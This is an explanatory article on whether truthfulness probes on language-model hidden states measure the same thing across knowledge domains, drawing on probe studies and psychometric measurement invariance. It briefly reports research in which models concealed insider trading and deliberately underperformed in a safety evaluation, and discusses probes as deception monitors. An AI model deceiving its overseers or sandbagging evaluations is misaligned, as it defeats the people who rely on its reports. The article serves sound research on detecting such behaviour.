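# Do truthfulness probes measure the same thing across knowledge domains?

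## Truthfulness probes and the question of equal measurement

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing text to score whether a statement or answer is true. Researchers build these probes because a model can state a false answer as fluently as a true one, which makes its wording a poor guide to truth. They train most probes on short factual sentences about cities, animals or word meanings, but users then want to apply them to science, law, arithmetic, or what a model reports about itself. Whether a score of, say, 0.8 means the same thing in each domain is a measurement question, and people who design tests for humans have long faced a similar one.

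### Hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, each usually a word or part of one. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studied two models, one of which, OPT-6.7b, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A ten-token sentence yields 320 hidden states, each a point in 4,096-dimensional space. A probe usually uses one of these hidden states as its input.

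The choice of token matters a good deal because a token's state can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The state for "Paris" in "Paris is in Japan", for example, can't reflect the word "Japan". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for the states that represent whether the whole statement is true. They ran a model on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, copied its hidden states one at a time into a run on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Some influential states were at the city's name, and some were at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. The rest were at the statement's last word and its full stop, so for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, they used the state at the full stop in layer 15.

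### Building a probe

To build a probe, researchers run examples with gold labels, which mark them as true or false, through the model. They save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, then train a classifier on the saved states. A linear probe finds one direction in the hidden-state space, called the truth direction, along which true examples lie further out than false ones.

The simplest way to find it is to subtract averages. If m₁ is the mean hidden state of the true cases and m₀ that of the false ones, the direction is w = m₁ − m₀. With m as the midpoint between the two means, a new hidden state h gets

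score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The score is the distance from the midpoint along the direction, positive on the true side.

Logistic regression instead searches for the weights w and the constant b that make the gold labels most probable under

p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and so returns a number between 0 and 1.

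An invented example in two dimensions shows that the choice matters. Suppose two false statements have hidden states (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and two true ones have (2, 4) and (4, 4). The means are (0, 0) and (3, 4), so their difference is w = (3, 4), with length 5, and their midpoint is (1.5, 2). A new statement at (4, 1) scores (2.5 × 3 − 1 × 4) / 5 = 0.7, which counts as true. One at (0, 3) scores −0.1, which narrowly counts as false.

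When a straight line can separate the classes perfectly, as here, logistic regression approaches the line with the widest gap on either side. The resulting probe direction is (1, 4), which gives the horizontal coordinate less weight because it varies a lot within each class. This probe classifies (4, 1) as false and (0, 3) as true. Both probes classify all four training cases correctly but disagree on both new ones. Marks and Tegmark use a similar picture to argue for the difference of means. They argue that if the directions for truth and some other feature are not perpendicular, logistic regression gives a direction tilted away from the truth direction, which avoids interference from the other feature.

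### Four things a probe can learn to score

People call all of these "truth", but gold labels differ from study to study, and a probe learns whatever its labels separate.

The labels may mark the truth of a statement that someone else wrote and the model only processes. Marks and Tegmark study only this case and explicitly exclude correct question answering, deception, and compliance with a request to answer wrongly.

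Labels may instead mark whether the model's own answer is correct. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) saved the hidden state at the last token of a question, before the model had started to answer, then let the model answer and graded the result. The label depends on both the question and the model, so the same trivia question can be a positive case for a large model and a negative case for a small one.

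A third target is the fabricated entity, an invented name, date or citation inside a longer answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had a second language model with web search check each entity, and they counted an entity as fabricated if that model could not support it. Their probe applies the logistic formula to every token and gives an entity the highest score among its tokens. A high score here indicates fabrication. The gold labels are imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and in a test with planted errors, the checking model caught 80.6% of them but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

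Finally, some probes target deliberate lying. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained one probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and another on simple role-play. They tested the probes on cases where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed in a safety evaluation. Labels are hardest to get right for this target because a lie requires both a false statement and knowledge that it is false. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned whole models rather than fitting probes. To label lies, they asked each question neutrally, then again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. When another model reviewed those labels with full information, about a quarter of them changed.

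The four probes should sometimes disagree about the same sentence. Suppose a model, asked about a real appeal case, names the case and the court correctly but, by honest mistake, reverses the holding (the court's ruling on the legal question before it). The probes for false statements and incorrect answers should flag the sentence, but the probes for invented entities and lies should not.

### How the idea of a truth direction arose

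Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, chemical elements and companies, and always tested their classifier on a topic it had not trained on. It averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, its accuracy showed that the models contained information about truth but did not identify a direction that represents it. Accuracy also varied by topic. At Llama 2's best layer, it was 92% on cities and 69% on chemical elements, a difference Azaria and Mitchell attributed to the model's training data containing more text about cities. If that guess is right, the classifier's score depends on how well a model knows a subject as well as on whether the sentence is true.

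Linear probes by other groups in the same period suggested that one direction might be enough to separate true statements from false ones. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on sentences containing the word "not", as they would if they had learned something merely correlated with truth.

Marks and Tegmark addressed the objection with cleaner data. Each of their datasets contained simple sentences built on one template, and they included negated and compound versions. In the larger models, true and false sentences separated visibly along straight lines. Probes trained only on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy. Adding a probe's direction to the hidden states of a false statement also made the model more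 likely to label the statement TRUE. On a scale where 1 means the model does so as confidently as for a true statement, a difference-of-means direction from plain and negated city sentences scored 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B, compared with 0.33 for logistic regression.

Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes had merely found probable text. In negated sentences, the most likely completion can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model rates "France" the most likely country. Probes that had learned to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such sentences. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their results cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", because all their statements are simple and uncontroversial. The workshop abstract of *The Geometry of Truth* made the claim for language models in general, but the later version limits it to models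 of sufficient scale.

It is less clear why training produces such a direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest one explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If true sentences tend to occur near other true ones, and false near false, then tracking whether the text so far is true or false helps a model predict what comes next. A one-layer model trained on such data first memorised individual facts and only much later began to separate true from false linearly.

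### AUROC and the transfer matrix

Accuracy depends on a threshold, the score above which a sentence counts as true, and a threshold that works on one set of sentences can fail on another. Azaria and Mitchell found this when they tested their classifiers on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b. With a threshold of 0.5, accuracy at the best layer was 64%, and the classifiers labeled roughly 70% of the sentences true when only 49% were. They then used part of the data to choose a new threshold, about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest was 71%.

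AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. If two true statements score 1.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.9 and −1.1, three of the four true–false pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and a value near 0 means the probe separates the cases well but backwards. Because AUROC measures only the order of the scores, anyone who has to act on a probe still needs a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. They also report that a threshold flagging 1% of ordinary chat catches 95–99% of deceptive responses.

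To test how well probes transfer, researchers train one on each domain, test each on every domain, and arrange the results in a grid called the transfer matrix. The diagonal cells show how each probe does on the domain it was trained on, and the other cells show how it does on different domains. The table gives accuracies for four transfers from Marks and Tegmark's experiments, where chance is again 0.5. The last column comes from *How High Is 0.6?*, in which Garg (2026) trained classifiers on the same sentences using only fragments of their wording and no language model.

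| Trained on | Tested on | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "larger than" | "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| cities | negated cities | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| cities and negated cities | negated Spanish translations | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

The top row is instructive because a "larger than" sentence is true exactly when its first number is bigger. Tests on those sentences therefore can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for whether the first number is bigger. In "smaller than" sentences the two properties are opposites, so a truth probe would still work, while a first-number-is-bigger probe would get everything wrong. In the 13B model, the probe gets nearly everything wrong. Training on both kinds of sentence removes this shortcut, and the resulting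 probe works even on Spanish vocabulary.

The layer can make the same difference. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026)

 reports that probes fitted to plain factual statements in layers 4 to 10 reach near-perfect AUROC at home and an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, a reversal that goes away in the middle layers. Whether models have one general truth direction or several narrower ones is still in dispute; Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both kinds exist side by side.

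### The same question in a mathematics test

A mathematics problem told as a long story also tests reading. If two students are equally good at mathematics but one is still learning English, that student will get the problem wrong more often. Liu and Bradley (2021), in *Differential Item Functioning Among English Language Learners on a Large-Scale Mathematics Assessment*, used three statistical methods to check real test questions for this effect. All three methods flagged the same ten questions, and all ten favoured students who were not English learners.

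Psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, has terms for the parts of this problem. The construct is the property a test is meant to measure, here mathematical skill. An indicator is anything observable that should vary with the construct, such as the answer to one question. Measurement invariance holds when people who are equal on the construct have the same distribution of scores regardless of group. Differential item functioning, or DIF, occurs when a single indicator violates this invariance, so that people matched on the construct respond to it differently depending on their group.

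Matching students by skill is essential. English learners may score lower on a question because they have had less mathematics teaching, in which case the gap reflects a real difference in skill. Only a gap between students of equal skill is evidence of a problem with the question.

For a probe, statements correspond to students, knowledge domains to groups, and the probe's score to the answer. Suppose a probe trained on trivia gives most true trivia statements a score above 0.8, and someone then uses it to check a model's summaries of court rulings. Holdings are written in longer sentences, full of case names and qualifications, and many may be rare in the model's training data. If true holdings typically score 0.6, a reader who keeps the threshold at 0.8 will reject correct statements of law. A low average across all the holdings would not show that the probe scores true holdings lower,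 since more of the holdings might be false. Testing for this requires comparing true holdings with true trivia, and false holdings with false trivia, to see whether the scores still differ.

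## Stating what the score is meant to measure

Comparing a probe's scores on true holdings and true trivia makes sense only if the score is meant to track truth, which isn't the case for a lie detector. So anyone testing a probe across domains first has to say which property the score is meant to measure and which other properties could produce similar scores.

### Rival constructs

The sentences available for training make it hard to tell whether a probe measures truth or a similar property. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that probe builders need sentences whose truth value the model has probably learned and that people can label without argument. This excludes "France is hexagonal" and claims about how a higher minimum wage would affect unemployment. Among the remaining sentences, many properties nearly coincide with truth, such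 as being true and commonly believed, true and easy to verify online, or true and written in the style of Wikipedia. A probe for any of these would do well on the usual test sets. But users most want a probe for sentences that nobody can label yet, where these properties may no longer coincide with truth.

The table lists the main rivals to truth and where each would part from it.

| A high score may mean that | Where this parts from truth |
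|---|---|
| the model believes the statement | popular misconceptions; facts that changed after training |
| the model is confident | questions that combine several known facts |
| the model recalled something it had stored | famous people and places, where a strong association can give a wrong answer; arithmetic, where a right answer may need calculation |
| the question is easy | any mixture of an easy subject and a hard one |
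| the wording is typical | legal prose, translations, text with typing errors |
| the prompt calls for this answer | fiction, role-play, leading questions, source documents with errors |

The most detailed evidence concerns recall. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, gave two models 12,293 factual prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They sorted the wrong answers into two kinds by stopping later tokens from drawing on the subject's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning that the model had relied on something it had learned about the subject, as when it says Obama was born in Chicago. They called the other errors unassociated. On LLaMA-3-8B, existing detectors separated unassociated errors from correct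 answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the range was 0.48 to 0.69, as we would expect if the detectors mostly score recall.

The mix of errors depends on how well known the subject is. For the people and places with the fewest Wikipedia views, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated ones. For those with the most views, the figures were 34% and 14%. Associated errors therefore make up about 1% of all errors on obscure subjects and 29% on famous ones, so the same detector could look much better on the obscure ones. Some of the resemblance between associated errors and correct answers comes from the sorting rule, which classes errors as associated when they depend heavily on the subject's name. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but found the same resemblance when they corrupted the hidden states themselves. The signal may also have more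 than one source. According to *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), it comes mainly from information flowing from question to answer when the model knows the fact, and from patterns in the generated answer when it doesn't.

A model's confidence can be a weak guide to whether its answer is correct. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested a Llama model on questions about scientists that it often got wrong even though it could answer the two underlying facts separately. On questions where it demonstrably knew both facts, detectors based on its uncertainty had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.59, because it was often confident in its errors. Detectors that use internal states reached 0.57 to 0.73, so they seem to capture slightly more than confidence here.

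*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) warns that a probe can also predict errors just by recognising what a question is about. Suppose a model answers 80% of science questions and 40% of history questions correctly, and a probe gives every science question a score of 1 and every history question a score of 0. On an equal mixture of the two subjects, the probe's AUROC for correctness is 0.71, counting ties as half. Within either subject it is 0.5, because the probe gives correct and incorrect answers the same score.

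Context is harder to handle than other confounds because it should sometimes affect the score. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) placed supporting and contradicting sentences before a statement and found that truth probes respond to them. Some of this effect is expected if Ravfogel and colleagues are right that models track truth because true sentences tend to occur near other true ones. The effect is desirable if the score is meant to measure what the model believes given the prompt, but not if it is meant to measure truth, since a false premise in a source document could then raise the score of a false summary.

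### Four standards for a belief representation

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe can extract accurate scores from hidden states without finding anything that deserves to be called the model's belief. In their analogy, a forecaster predicts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong, then reversing his answer. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them and buys stocks based on his own view. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) later proposed four standards for a belief representation, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

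- Accuracy: the decoded scores should mostly be right on statements where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the scores should respect logic and paraphrase. A high score for "Paris is in France" should go with a low one for "Paris is not in France", and the same method should work on compound sentences.
- Uniformity: the representation, and the way of decoding it, should be the same across subjects.
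- Use: the model should draw on the representation when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and checking whether the model's answers get worse in the expected way.

A probe's scores can be logically coherent without measuring truth. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to train probes without gold labels, using pairs made of a statement and its negation. The method rewards a probe for giving the two statements scores that add up to 1 and lie far apart. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to LLaMA 30b, a model with 33 billion parameters, the final-layer probe gave an average score of 0.968 to sentences without a negation and 0.035 to sentences with one. The probe met the method's requirements almost perfectly by detecting "not", but its accuracy at distinguishing true statements from false ones was 55%.

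Good evidence for one standard does not establish the others. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applied the four standards to representations of emotion in language models. It found strong evidence of use, since changing those representations changed the models' behaviour, but concluded that uniformity had not yet been established.

Uniformity is the philosophical counterpart of measurement invariance. Both require that one rule for interpreting the measurement work in every domain, so that a user can apply the rule learned in domains with an answer key to domains without one. Herrmann and Levinstein are strict about what counts as the same rule. If a model stored truth along one dimension but reversed the direction for some subjects, they would count that as a different way of decoding. Invariance is stricter still, because it concerns the whole distribution of scores. Two domains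 could share exactly the same truth direction while true statements scored much lower along it in one domain than in the other, as in the court rulings example.

One reason to treat uniformity as a matter of degree is that Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall somewhere between having a single truth direction for every sentence and having no consistent direction even within a narrow subject. Another is that they regard uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would still be tracking it in some sense, but nobody could read its beliefs on a new subject without first working out where to look. Better methods could make those beliefs easier to read. For example, if a theory predicted which layer represents whether a compound sentence is true, a decoder that switched layers accordingly could work across many subjects and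 so count as highly uniform.

One way to judge how well a single shared direction works is to compare it with a probe that can use all the dimensions. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) made this comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the single direction had an AUROC of 0.938 and the full probe 0.989. On a mixture of two more varied datasets, the figures were 0.638 and 0.841. Some of the drop reflects facts the model didn't know, but the much wider gap between the two suggests that a single direction works poorly on mixed material.

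### Why accuracy cannot settle the matter

Even a perfect AUROC leaves the construct open. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof. Let T be 1 for cases that have the target property and 0 for the rest, and let N be 1 when a nuisance is present and 0 when it is absent. Compare two scores:

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1

Under s₂, positive cases score 1 or 1 + α and negative cases score 0 or α. Since α is below 1, every positive case outranks every negative one, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But changing N while holding T fixed changes s₂ by α and does not affect s₁.

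The difference can make a threshold set in one domain fail in another. Suppose T is truth, N is short, plain wording, and α is 0.8. If all the trivia sentences are short and plain, true ones score 1.8 and false ones 0.8. A user might set the threshold halfway, at 1.3. If none of the legal sentences are short and plain, true holdings score 1 and false ones 0. Every true holding then falls below the threshold, even though the AUROC is 1 for trivia, for law and for the two combined.

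To find out how much real probes differ in this way, Klein compared probes on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. None of the probes targeted truth. In one setting, for instance, the target was whether a restaurant review praised the service, and the nuisance was whether it praised the food. Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes per setting, varying the layer and the fitting method, on data where target and nuisance agreed 90% of the time.

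The main test used edits that changed only the nuisance feature. Human writers had changed the opinion of the food in a review while leaving the service alone. For the other settings, a language model swapped the gender in a biography, replaced "doesn't work" with "fails", or turned "Received this book promptly" into "I received this book promptly". That model and one from the Qwen family then judged all the edits, including the human ones, and Klein kept only those both models accepted. Nuisance sensitivity is the average shift in score after such an edit, divided by the average score gap between positive and negative cases. A value of 0 means no net shift, and 1 means the edit moves the score as far as a change of class would.

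The table shows the range of nuisance sensitivity among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best.

| Target | Nuisance | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| praise or criticism of service | praise or criticism of food | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| surgeon or nurse | gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
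| negative product review | first-person wording | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| negative product review | negation words | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

For some of the best "service" probes, rewriting only the remarks about food moved the score most of the way to the opposite rating for service. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, produced median shifts of only 0.01 to 0.06, so the probes weren't just reacting to any change in the text. Choosing the most accurate probe did not reliably prevent this problem, since the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

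The two rows on product reviews show that the dependence comes from correlations in the training sample, whether or not they exist outside it. In ordinary reviews, negation words are more common when the opinion is negative, while first-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative reviews. Yet after training on data that tied each nuisance equally tightly to the target, the probes came to depend on first-person wording at least as much as on negation.

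When Klein broke that correlation, so that target and nuisance agreed only half the time, the net effect mostly disappeared. Sensitivity stayed within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and product reviews. Some of the effect remained for restaurants, where sensitivity ranged from 0.02 to 0.28 for the best Qwen probes and individual scores there still moved noticeably in both directions. For restaurants, the hidden-state directions for service and food are similar, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 (1 would mean the same direction). Balanced training data can't fully separate two properties that the model represents along similar directions.

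Klein also tried choosing probes by their AUROC on development cases where target and nuisance disagree, such as good service with bad food. This rule, combined with a probe that removes the nuisance direction before fitting, lowered sensitivity for the Qwen restaurant probes from 0.69 to 0.34 and lowered AUROC by 0.007. The rule needs nuisance labels but no edited texts.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to truth probes. The edits are also imperfect, as two other language models judged 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits to be wrong, often because the edit changed how strong the opinion was. But the proof about s₁ and s₂ holds for any target, and truth also has a well-studied nuisance factor.

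### Negation, a worked case

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers for LLaMA 30b. Accuracy on scientific facts was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer. When they negated these sentences, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. A classifier that ignored "not" would have scored about 18%, so the classifiers were not simply ignoring the word. They then trained new classifiers on all the original sentences plus 550 negated statements about companies. These scored 53% to 60% on the negated facts.

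*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explained the failure with two directions instead of one. The first separates true from false statements in general. The second also separates them, but which side is true depends on the statement's polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated).

A little algebra shows why this can turn a good probe backwards. Write τ = 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p = 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Ignoring noise, and with m as the average for the polarity in question, the hidden state is

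h = m + τg + τpq

where g is the general component and q the polarity-dependent one. Subtracting the average for false affirmative statements from that for true ones gives a probe direction proportional to g + q. Among negated statements, truth moves the hidden state along g − q. The probe's response to truth there is proportional to

(g + q) · (g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖²

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences still works on negated ones if g is longer than q, is useless on them if g and q are equally long, and gives reversed labels if q is longer. Adding the affirmative and negated truth directions cancels q and leaves the general truth direction, g.

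Vicidomini found the reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative facts had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, obtained from the sum, scored 0.954 on the negated facts. The affirmative and negated directions had a cosine of −0.415, so by the algebra above, q was longer than g at that layer. The balance between the two varies with depth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that the polarity-dependent direction dominated early layers and the general one was dominant by the middle layers.

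The polarity-dependent direction also has a natural interpretation, because the product τp is 1 exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" removed. For example, "Paris is not in Japan" is true, but "Paris is in Japan" is false, so τp is −1. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found separate directions in Llama-2 for truth, for the truth of this un-negated claim, and for polarity. In a dataset of only affirmative sentences, each statement is identical to its un-negated claim, so the nuisance agrees with the target 100% of the time, compared with 90% in Klein's experiments. No amount of such data can separate the two.

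Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in several models, including Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Their classifier based on the general direction detected simple lies with 95% accuracy. For more realistic lies, the conference abstract reports 82%, while their slides report 93.8% on 52 scenarios. Either result is a large improvement on a probe that fails on negated statements, but it doesn't show that the general direction is unaffected by other attributes of the statements. In an online comment on the paper, Kieron Kretschmar asked whether the general direction might also be a mixture. The effect of polarity was found because someone varied polarity, and other effects could go unnoticed until someone varies the relevant attribute. For example, a feature that is on for true statements in English and for false ones in French would pass every test in English and reverse in French.

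### Typical wording

A probe may fail on new wording because it learned the wrong direction, or because the model no longer represents truth clearly enough for any such probe to find. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) separated these two causes by training a fresh probe on each altered version of a dataset. A fresh nonlinear probe did about as well on negated sentences as on the originals. The model's hidden states therefore still differed between true and false sentences, so the fault in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment was in the trained probe.

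Other changes did more damage. The team added typing errors and stray punctuation, reordered sentences in the manner of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual the resulting text was by its perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here n is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model assigns to each token uᵢ. If the model assigns every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Perplexity rises as the text gets less predictable. On Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, all three methods tested on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose. The same happened on three other datasets and, to varying degrees, in all four model families.

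When Haller and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, AUROC started higher but fell at nearly the same rate, so the model's lack of knowledge doesn't explain the decline. Perplexity doesn't fully explain it either, because translation barely raised perplexity but made the probes perform much worse.

The differences between subjects matter most for comparing domains. Probes separated true from false well on sociology and marketing questions, even after the text was altered. High-school world history also started with a high AUROC but lost it quickly under small changes, perhaps because its questions are long. Two subjects can therefore look equally measurable on clean text but differ once the wording changes. As the team concedes, scrambled punctuation poorly represents how lawyers or chemists write. The AUROCs also come from freshly trained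 probes, so they don't show how a fixed probe's scores would shift. But the results are good reason to list wording as a nuisance when comparing almost any two domains.

### Naming, balancing and editing nuisances

In practice, this comes down to three steps before any statistical test of invariance.

1. Name the construct in one sentence, then list the nuisances that differ between the domains. For trivia and court rulings, the list might include sentence length, perplexity, negation, how well known the subjects are, and whether the model sees a source document. Each needs a label or a measurement for every case.

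2. Balance the nuisances in two ways. In the training data, each should be equally common among true and false statements, so that the probe gains nothing by learning it. In the test data, each should also be equally common across domains among statements with the same gold label. Under the score T + αN, true statements average 1 + αr, where r is the share of them with the nuisance. If r is 0.9 in trivia and 0.2 in law, true holdings will average 0.7α lower even though they are just as true.

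3. Edit each nuisance alone, in every domain, and compare the shift in score with the gap between true and false statements. Placebo edits of similar size show how much the score moves for any change at all. Average the absolute shifts as well as the signed ones, since opposite movements can cancel. Negation needs special care because inserting "not" also changes the truth value. An edit that keeps it fixed has to change something else too, for example from "Paris is in France" to "Paris is not in Japan".

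## What equal measurement requires and what AUROC hides

Balancing the known nuisances doesn't control for unknown ones, so a tester also has to compare the scores themselves. This comparison requires an exact definition of measuring the same thing in two domains.

### The formal definition

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave a definition that psychometricians still use, and credited it to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh. Write S for the score, T for the construct and j for the domain. The score is measurement invariant if

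F(s | t, j) = F(s | t) for all s, t and j

where F(s | t, j) is the probability that a case from domain j, with value t on the construct, scores s or lower. There is no j on the right-hand side. Once we know where a statement stands on the construct, its domain gives no further help in predicting its score.

An invariant truth probe can still give legal statements a lower average than trivia, if fewer of them are true.

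Invariance is always relative to a particular division into groups. Meredith warns that a test can be invariant between men and women but not if they are also divided by age. Similarly, a probe could be invariant between trivia and law as a whole but not between contract law and criminal law.

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) apply the definition to language models that take personality tests written for people. They argue that comparing the scores of two populations is valid only if the test is invariant between the populations. The same requirement applies here, where the test-takers are statements rather than language models.

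### Intercept, loading and error

A linear model breaks the definition into parts that a tester can check separately:

S = νⱼ + λⱼT + εⱼ

The intercept νⱼ is the average score in domain j when the construct is zero. The loading λⱼ is how much the average score rises when the construct rises by one. The error εⱼ covers everything else that moves the score, and has mean zero and standard deviation σⱼ. The subscript j means that these values can differ between domains. Invariance requires the intercept, the loading and the error distribution to be the same in every domain.

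If the construct is truth, we can code it with the gold label, 1 for true and 0 for false. The intercept is then the average score of the false statements, and the loading is the average score of the true statements minus the intercept. In the earlier example where short, plain wording added 0.8 to every trivia score, trivia has an intercept of 0.8, law has an intercept of 0, and both have a loading of 1.

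Equal measurement is harder to test if the construct is unobserved, such as how strongly the model believes a statement. A low average score in law could then come from a lower intercept or weaker beliefs. Distinguishing the two requires several probes and a factor model, because one probe's scores are not enough.

Psychometricians distinguish four levels of invariance, each adding a condition to the one before.

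| Level | What the domains must share | What a user can then do |
|---|---|---|
| configural | the score rises with the construct | rank statements within a domain |
| metric | the same loading | compare differences in score |
| scalar, or strong | the same intercept | compare average scores |
| strict | the same error variance | use one threshold for all domains |

With several probes, configural invariance also requires each probe to respond to the same constructs in every domain. Configural invariance is a weak condition, but it is enough for some tasks. Someone who has time to check only fifty of a thousand court summaries can check the fifty with the lowest scores, even if the same scores would mean something different in another domain.

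The metric level requires equal loadings, which make changes in score comparable across domains. Suppose a misleading source document lowers the scores of true statements by 0.5 on average in both trivia and law. If the loading is 2 in trivia and 1 in law, the drop covers a quarter of the distance from true to false in trivia but half of it in law.

Invariance requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, which examines the IQ scores of minority groups, reports that many people believe equal loadings are enough and can overlook bias because they never test the intercepts. Meredith analysed 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. A single set of loadings on three abilities worked for both sexes, but the model fitted well only when he let some intercepts and error variances differ. One of the differing intercepts was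 for an arithmetic test, so a man and a woman with the same three abilities would have different expected scores on it.

Equal averages still don't justify a shared threshold. Suppose false statements score 0 on average and true ones score 2 in both domains, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 1 in trivia and 2 in law. With a threshold of 1, the probe accepts 84% of true statements and 16% of false ones in trivia, but 69% of true statements and 31% of false ones in law. Meredith makes the same point about job applicants, noting that if a test is noisier for one group, equally qualified people have different chances of being chosen. He concludes that strict invariance is essential for anyone who uses tests in practice, and Wu, Li and Zumbo call it a necessary condition for comparing a construct across countries.

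Meredith describes all these forms of invariance as idealizations that nobody can finally establish in practice. For a probe, the realistic aim is to find out how large the violations are and whether they matter for the intended use. Matching means and variances also doesn't quite satisfy the full definition, since two distributions can agree on both and still have different shapes.

### Differences that AUROC misses

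Most studies of probe transfer report AUROC within each test domain, and this number can stay the same while the meaning of a score changes completely. Write N(m, σ) for a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ. Suppose a probe gives these scores:

- trivia: false statements N(0, 1), true statements N(2, 1)
- law: false statements N(−1.5, 1), true statements N(0.5, 1)

The law intercept is 1.5 lower than the trivia intercept and nothing else differs, so AUROC is 0.92 in both domains. But a threshold of 1, halfway between the two trivia averages, accepts 84% of true trivia statements and only 31% of true legal ones. It also accepts 16% of false trivia statements and 0.6% of false legal ones. If half the statements in each domain are true, accuracy is 84% on trivia and 65% on law.

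The algebra shows why AUROC doesn't change. Pick one true and one false statement at random from the same domain and subtract the false one's score from the true one's. The intercept cancels, leaving a bell curve with mean λ and standard deviation σ√2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(λ / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of N(0, 1) that lies below z. With λ = 2 and σ = 1, this is Φ(1.41), or 0.92. The intercept appears nowhere in the formula, and the loading appears only in proportion to the error. If someone halves every legal score, both λ and σ halve and AUROC stays put. More generally, applying any increasing function to all the scores in a domain preserves their order, and so leaves AUROC unchanged.

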